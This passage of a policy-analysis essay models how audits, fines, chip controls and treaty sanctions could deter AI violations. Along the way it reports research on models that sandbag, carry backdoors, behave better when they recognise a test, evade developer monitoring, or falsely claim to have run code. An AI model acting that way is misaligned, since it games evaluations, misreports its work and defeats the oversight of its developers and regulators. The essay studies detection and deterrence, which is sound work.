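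| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | Human team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Researcher with AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the sandbagging study, the auditors flagged clean models more often than sandbagging ones, so if every flag had led to a penalty, no penalty could have deterred anyone. But the opposing team had given two of the clean models odd habits, such as double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Taylor and colleagues also warn that they tested too few models to estimate error rates. Anthropic's perfect score also comes from too small a sample. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent, and raising no false alarms on two clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84 per cent.

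Some methods work no better than chance at telling flawed models from clean ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried ten standard ways of provoking a hidden behaviour on five flawed models and five clean counterparts. The two groups showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then retrained a small part of each model on examples of the behaviour, and the flawed models picked it up faster than the clean ones. This worked even for some flaws that nobody had planted, such as one model's habit of falsely claiming to have run code. However, auditors must already suspect a specific behaviour to use this method, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with others in a realistic audit.

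They also tested seven models from the AuditBench project, chosen because they clearly showed their planted behaviour. Researchers therefore have to check that a planted flaw is present before counting a failure to find it as a miss.

### Flaws that nobody chose

In the formulas for the floor and the ceiling, a party decides whether to violate. A government knows whether it has built a secret enrichment plant, but a developer may not know that its model has a harmful tendency. The developer can choose how carefully to train and test the model, but care does not guarantee a good result.

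Suppose that 20 per cent of careless developers' models have a harmful tendency, compared with 5 per cent of careful developers' models. Auditors find 58 per cent of the flaws, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, and wrongly report one in 5 per cent of clean models. All these numbers except the 58 per cent are made up. If every report leads to a penalty, the chances of one are:

- Careless developer: 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 15.6 per cent
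- Careful developer: 0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.7 per cent

The difference is only eight percentage points, so the penalty has to be at least 12.6 times what a developer saves by being careless. It can be at most 13.1 times the membership surplus. If developers had chosen their models' flaws deliberately, the minimum would have been 1.9 times the gain and the maximum 20 times the surplus.

More than a third of the careful developer's risk comes from correct findings about flaws it had tried to avoid. Better auditors would not remove that part of the risk, but a rule could remove it by punishing poor testing or concealment instead of the flaw itself.

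### Why most alarms may be false

As with treaty violations, the rarer a flaw is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoors, which are hidden instructions that a secret phrase activates. For one type of backdoor, the scanner detected 36 of 41 tampered models, or 87.8 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25 per cent.

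If auditors scan 1,000 models and ten have a backdoor, the scanner should find about nine of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 990 clean models, it produces about 50 false alarms, so 85 per cent of all alarms are false. Nobody knows how common such backdoors are, so the table shows two possible rates.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false, if 1 model in 100 has a backdoor | Share if 1 in 1,000 has one |
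|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 53% | 92% |
| 5% | 85% | 98% |
| 25% | 97% | Over 99% |

The formulas for the floor and the ceiling do not depend on how rare violations are. But a government that punishes only when it is more than half sure of guilt would ignore most of these alarms, so p would be close to zero.

Follow-up can help if it relies on different evidence. Suppose a second test confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. In the example with 50 false alarms, about eight true alarms and two or three false ones would remain, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be false.

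A very low false-alarm rate is hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, auditors would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The models would also have to resemble the ones that real developers submit. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one detector had no false alarms on models trained in one way, but flagged two of six clean models trained more slowly. Correcting for the size of the changes training had made to each model removed both false alarms. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests went wrong in a similar way because they relied on a formula based on tests in Nevada.

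### Repeating an audit that misses the same things

If one audit finds half of all flaws, three independent audits would find 87.5 per cent. But auditors who use similar methods may all overlook the same flaws. Suppose 40 per cent of flaws are invisible to every auditor, and each audit independently finds five sixths of the rest. One audit still finds half of all flaws, but three find only 59.7 per cent, and no number of audits will find more than 60 per cent.

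False accusations may still accumulate. If each audit wrongly accuses 5 per cent of clean models, independently of the others, and any accusation leads to a penalty, the effects are:

| | p | q | Floor, as a multiple of the gain | Ceiling, as a multiple of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 50% | 5% | 2.2 | 20 |
| Three independent audits | 87.5% | 14.3% | 1.4 | 7 |
| Three audits with a shared blind spot | 59.7% | 14.3% | 2.2 | 7 |

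With a shared blind spot, the two extra audits leave the floor where it was and cut the ceiling by almost two thirds.

The AuditBench results suggest such blind spots. Using ordinary chat, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs on one set of models. Ten independent runs would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success at the average success rate of 35.5 per cent, but a 48 per cent chance at a rate of one in 16.

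Even when repetition turns up evidence, auditors have to recognise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The researchers let it write 512 passages without a prompt, and one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, generating about 1,200 more would take little compute and give a 90 per cent chance of at least one other related passage. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who did not would have no reason to find one mention of Harry Potter among 1,200 passages suspicious.

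### Models that recognise a test

Unlike plutonium, an AI model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so detection may get worse as models become able to do more harm.

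Suppose auditors find 58 per cent of the flaws in models that do not recognise the audit and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of clean models. If half of the flawed models recognise the audit and behave well throughout, the detection rate p falls to 29 per cent and the penalty floor rises from 1.9 to 4.2 times the gain. Repeating the same audit will not help, because those models will recognise it again.

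Good results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's fairly open misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse. If METR saw much less misbehaviour in a future model, it might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An honest developer whose model had improved would then have trouble proving the improvement.

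### What auditors can do about these problems

Model auditors have some advantages over arms inspectors. They can copy a model and test it as often as they like, whereas nobody repeated Field Test 34. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools by running each one 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

Repetition is most useful when auditors vary their methods. One flaw planted in AuditBench's models was a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found it with ordinary chat, and tools that examined the models' internal activity did not help. Another tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, and they produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

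Auditors can also calibrate themselves by planting known flaws in some models and mixing in clean ones, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. This is like setting off an explosion of known size at a nuclear test site. A regulator could include such models in routine audits without telling the auditors which they were, and so measure both error rates. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, because researchers usually add them through short, narrow extra training. An auditor who finds 90 per cent of planted flaws may therefore find far fewer of the accidental ones. Including known accidental flaws, like the false claims about running code, would make the calibration more realistic.

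More access sometimes helps more than more tests. Permission to retrain the models made it possible to expose the sandbagging model that the auditors had cleared. Access to a model's internal activity has so far been less useful in AuditBench, where no tool that relied on it did as well as the best tools that only prompted the model.

To check whether a developer told the truth, auditors need a different kind of access, which covers staff, records and internal incidents. Auditors now rely mostly on what the developer chooses to share. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk from their own company's models as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside the report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and information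 about internal incidents. METR says that no outside test before release can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on unpublished information, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agreement that punished false reporting would have to let auditors report to the other parties without the developer's consent. Honest developers would then risk exposing trade secrets to their rivals.

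## What penalties AI rules can impose, and whether they fall in the workable range

An audit deters violations only if someone then makes the violator lose more than it expected to gain. Governments can fine a company, close a market to it or cut off its supply of chips. They have less leverage over another great power, and their main threat against it is to resume the AI race.

### Fines on developers

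Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. American state laws on the most advanced models set much lower limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

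In the forum post's example, a violator has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty and an honest developer has a 6 per cent chance. With those odds, a fine deters violations that would gain the developer up to 44 per cent of the fine.

| Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | 1.3% of turnover |
| €15 million | €6.6 million |
| $3 million | $1.3 million |
| $1 million | $0.44 million |

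For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum penalty is €600 million, which deters gains of up to €264 million, or less than five days' sales.

This may be enough for some of the duties in these laws. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company saves little by filing a report late, but a developer that hid a bad test result to launch months before its rivals could gain far more than five days' sales.

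The ceiling is a smaller problem for a large company. An honest developer with a 6 per cent chance of being wrongly fined 3 per cent of its turnover loses 0.18 per cent of turnover on average, and it will stay in the European market as long as that market is worth more to it than the loss. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum is 30 per cent of turnover, so the average loss would be 1.8 per cent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would probably not impose the maximum on a company that small.

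### Losing a market or a supply of chips

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Losing a market may cost much more than 3 per cent of turnover, depending on how long the exclusion lasts.

The membership surplus is what the developer earns in a year from selling in that market, after the cost of obeying the rules. If we ignore interest, being excluded for ten years costs the developer ten times this surplus. With the same error rates, the penalty must be at least 2.3 times the gain from cheating and at most 16.7 times the yearly surplus. If cheating is worth three years' surplus, the exclusion has to last between about seven and 17 years, so a recall of a few months would be far too short.

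A developer that uses its best model only internally has no sales of that model to lose, but it still needs chips. Cutting off new chips slows work on its next model but doesn't take away the chips and models it already has. The loss is therefore largest for a developer that is still expanding, and small for one that has nearly finished the project the rule was meant to stop.

A developer can also avoid future fines in Europe by withdrawing its products, but it loses that market and still has to pay any fine for past conduct if the Commission can find assets to collect from. Moving its headquarters doesn't help while it continues to sell in Europe, because the Act also covers foreign providers. Moving would help more against a national ban on training.

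MIRI proposes an international agreement that would stop companies from avoiding penalties by moving abroad. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, deny those countries chips and chip-making equipment, and prohibit their own citizens from assisting banned research anywhere. A company that moved would lose its customers in member countries, its suppliers and some of its staff. These measures depend on the agreement including the few countries that make advanced chips, and MIRI expects companies in countries outside it to lobby their governments against joining.

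### When the penalty is a renewed race

The most credible penalty a great power faces is that its rivals will stop restraining themselves. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out whether this would be enough to sustain a pause in AI development between two countries when one, the leader, starts six months ahead.

In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4. The countries split that 4 equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

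| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that secretly advances, known as a breakout, gains 0.7 over pausing. If the other country finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the violator's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a penalty of 2.2. Deterrence therefore requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. The penalty is effective because each country has a lot to lose from a race.

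The other country must find the breakout within the response window, before the violator overtakes it. In Gan's model, monitoring that produces m findings a month catches a violator within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, is enough.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, the number of findings a month. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so a country would rather not join if m is above 1.5/27, or 0.056. This limit works like the penalty ceiling, above which a country would also rather not join.

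The range narrows because computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. At month 18.9, the window falls below 6.9 months, and the countries then lose more from deterrence than they gain from the agreement.

Gan assumes that every finding is true. The last column of the table adds a probability q that a false finding sends both countries back to the race, whether the accused country was complying or cheating.

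| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Largest tolerable q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 43% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | None |

The monitoring needed for deterrence doesn't change, because a false finding ends the pause whether or not a country is cheating. But an honest country now gets the gain from cooperation only with probability 1 − q, so the largest monitoring burden it will accept shrinks by the same factor. An agreement that could survive a 43 per cent risk of a false finding at the start can survive only a 3 per cent risk at month 18.

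These tolerances are probably too high. If each country separately faces a risk q of a false finding, and a false finding against either one ends the pause, the limit on q at the start falls from 43 to 24 per cent. The calculation also holds q constant, but more monitoring may produce more false findings.

Follow-up investigation can reduce q, but it uses up part of the response window. Suppose q is 20 per cent, so that the agreement works until month 12. If an investigation cut q to 5 per cent, the agreement would work until about month 13 if the investigation took one month, but only until about month 10 if it took two.

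All these dates depend on numbers Gan chose as illustrations. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until at least month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last until month 10.9.

### Would the other country carry out the threat?

In Gan's example, a country that knows its rival is cheating prefers to restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But if the finding is false and the rival is innocent, restarting yields 1.0 instead of the 2.5 from pausing together. With these payoffs, restarting is worthwhile only if the country is more than 79 per cent sure that its rival has cheated.

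Inspectors may find a violation within the window and still not convince the other government in time. If that government had put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent beforehand, it would need evidence about 71 times more likely under cheating than under compliance.

The threat also becomes less credible as the race becomes more dangerous. In a variant, Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of his underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let its rival advance than join a race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout early in the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the scenario's risks are much lower, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost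 immediately.

Other sanctions could be added to the race. If a caught violator lost a further 1, a detection probability of only 0.7/3.2, or 22 per cent, would be enough to deter violations, and the agreement could survive with a shorter response window. But a falsely accused country would suffer the same sanction.

| Extra sanction | Window needed if q = 0 | If q = 10% | If q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
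| None | 6.9 months | 7.7 months | 9.8 months |
| 1 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 8.9 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 3.7 months | 26 months |

Heavier sanctions help a great deal when there are few false findings. At a false-finding rate of 30 per cent, a sanction of 1 helps slightly, but a sanction of 3 makes an honest country so reluctant to join that the agreement would need a window of 26 months. The window is only 12 months at the start, so there would be no agreement.

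### Penalties in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much heavier penalties. The draft agreement, written at MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

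Under the draft, each member would punish its own researchers and organisations for banned research, with penalties proportionate to the violation and large enough to deter it, but the draft gives no figures. It cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for disclosing secrets. Prison can deter people who would not personally pay a company's fine, but a government that had secretly ordered the research would be unlikely to prosecute the people who did it.

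The council could require a member state to accept more monitoring or give up chips, call for sanctions against it, or recommend "Protective Actions", which the draft calls a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The procedure is faster than the IAEA Board's handling of Iran, which took years. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the council orders a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council orders inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a council of 15 states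 that decides by majority.

A single member may take a Protective Action without waiting for a finding if it has "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The council reviews the action afterwards. The council can punish a member that acted without good reason, but it can't undo an air strike. An honest state would be exposed, as Iraq was in 2003, to the mistakes of any member able to attack it.

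In Gan's example, at the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 0.64 more than racing, after subtracting the cost of monitoring. If a strike would reduce a country's payoff by 10, an honest country would join only if the risk of a mistaken strike were at most 6.4 per cent. At month 18 the agreement is worth only 0.04 more than racing, so the acceptable risk falls to about 0.4 per cent.

These limits assume that a country is safe from attack if it stays out, but the draft also lets members act against outsiders. Joining could still increase the danger if inspections revealed which data centres to attack, as Iran says they did for its nuclear sites.

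Leaving would not end the penalty either. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a departing state must give 12 months' notice, remove or permanently disable its large groups of chips, and remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. None of the arms control treaties discussed earlier has exit terms like these. A state that refused to surrender its chips could still use them during the notice year, and in Gan's example a follower needs at most 12 months to catch up. Other members would have to secure the chips early in that year.

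### Chips that enforce an agreement

Chip technology might make some of these penalties unnecessary. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done or block certain work.

Their argument for stability compares continued cooperation, which they value at 1, with breaking the agreement first and starting a race. Cooperation is stable if

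value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first violator's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first violator's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before the violator has gained much of a lead.

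Aarne and Petrie also give a level of catastrophe risk above which nobody would break the agreement, even if certain to win. They put it at one divided by the value of winning, which is 67 per cent in this example. But their own inequality gives one minus that number, or 33 per cent, so a smaller risk is enough to deter violations.

The model has no false findings, but adding them would not deter honest countries from joining. A falsely accused country would end up in a race between equals, which is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675, to each country. It would have received the same without an agreement. As with other penalties that only end membership, there is no ceiling on the penalty unless joining has some other disadvantage, such as monitoring or lost secrets.

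Aarne and Petrie distinguish chips that only report what they do from chips that block forbidden work. Reporting chips let a country break the agreement suddenly, but its rivals can respond just as suddenly. Blocking chips prevent most violations, but if one country secretly found a way around the block, it could build a larger lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. They therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable.

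Chips could also require a regularly renewed operating licence. If a government claimed that 20,000 chips had been lost, the other members could let the chips' licences expire. A truthful government would lose nothing more, but a hidden data centre running on those chips would stop working. This penalty has almost no upper limit. It would not work on existing chips without the technology, or on chips whose protection somebody had defeated. Members would also need a rule to stop one government from switching off its rivals' chips for other reasons. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop working only if all of them withheld one.

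### Gains that no penalty can take back

All these penalties deter a violator only if it still has something to lose when the others respond. In Gan's example, a detection probability of 32 per cent removes the incentive for a breakout, but a country that attempts one succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A leader who miscalculates, or who expects to lose power soon, might still try.

Reducing cheating's chance of success to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. Each country would lose 5.2 as a result, more than the whole gain of 1.5 from cooperation. Enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk may therefore be worthwhile even when enough to reliably stop it is not.

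Deterrence is harder when sole control is worth more. If sole control were worth 12 instead of 4, the necessary detection probability would rise from 32 to 56 per cent. It never exceeds 70 per cent in this model, however valuable sole control becomes, because a violator caught in time loses sole control and goes back to sharing it, so the penalty grows too.

When two countries are equally advanced and merely passing the rival is decisive, there is no time to respond to a breakout, and no finite amount of monitoring deters one. If a decisive lead instead takes 12 months to build, the agreement can last until month 12.4. Gan's main example treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The danger from a breakout therefore depends heavily on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

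Copying creates a similar problem. Once a violator has trained a forbidden model and hidden copies of it, seizing the data centre does not remove the model, though it does limit how widely the violator can run it, since that takes many chips. Suppose the violation is worth 10 to the violator, of which 6 comes from running the model on a large scale, and the chance of being caught is 50 per cent. With no false accusations, the penalty has to reach 20 to deter the violation. Seizing the chips takes away 6, so the other members have to impose further penalties worth 14.

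Penalties work better before the model exists. The MIRI draft makes an undeclared group of chips a violation even if nobody has used it for training, so members can act while the violator has gained little. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so a rule this strict will catch more universities and companies that failed to register their equipment. A missing declaration alone should therefore carry a light penalty.

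Members could also lengthen the response window. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if members dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI, and accepted a shorter window. A less drastic measure would be to stop adding chips during a pause, which in Gan's model would stop the window from shrinking.

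### Alternatives to heavier sanctions

Governments can act on weaker evidence if the first response is mild. Suppose a country in Gan's example could have a suspected data centre frozen while inspectors visited it. The freeze stops a breakout and lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A country that saw only a 6 per cent chance that the other side was cheating would then do better to ask for a freeze than to wait, whereas it would need to be 79 per cent sure before restarting the race.

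A freeze alone is a poor deterrent. A violator that is caught returns to a pause worth 2.4, only 0.8 less than the 3.2 it hoped for, so deterrence would require an 88 per cent chance of detection. The freeze has to lead to a heavier penalty if inspectors confirm the violation. This sequence protects honest countries better than an immediate restart, if the accused country lets the inspectors in.

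Deposits would make the heavier penalty more certain. A country could place money or chips under the control of a neutral body and lose them after a confirmed violation. Unlike sanctions, forfeiture doesn't require other governments to accept new costs when the penalty is imposed, and the violator can't avoid it by leaving the agreement. In the table of extra sanctions, a deposit of 1 has the same effect as a sanction of 1, including the harm when findings are often false. The neutral body could return a deposit if new evidence cleared the country. It should not give forfeited deposits to the accuser, because the accuser could then profit from a false accusation.

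Developers could post deposits too. With the error rates used for the fines, a deposit of 10 per cent of turnover would deter gains of up to 4.4 per cent, more than three times what the European maximum fine would deter. A young company with little cash might be unable to afford a deposit, so requiring one could favour its established competitors.

Benefits for members make expulsion a harsher penalty and also raise the ceiling on workable penalties. MIRI suggests giving members access to shared computing clusters for approved uses and having rich members pay part of the monitoring costs of poorer ones. A member that cheated secretly would keep these benefits until it was caught, so they deter cheating less than benefits that depend on actual compliance.

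Gan gives an example of the second kind, in which both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause. This makes the pause safer and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6, without making a breakout more attractive. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. An ordinary benefit of 0.1, which a country that cheats would also receive, would extend it only to about month 22. An extra sanction would have to be about 0.5 to extend the agreement as much as the safety research does, and honest countries would risk suffering it by mistake.
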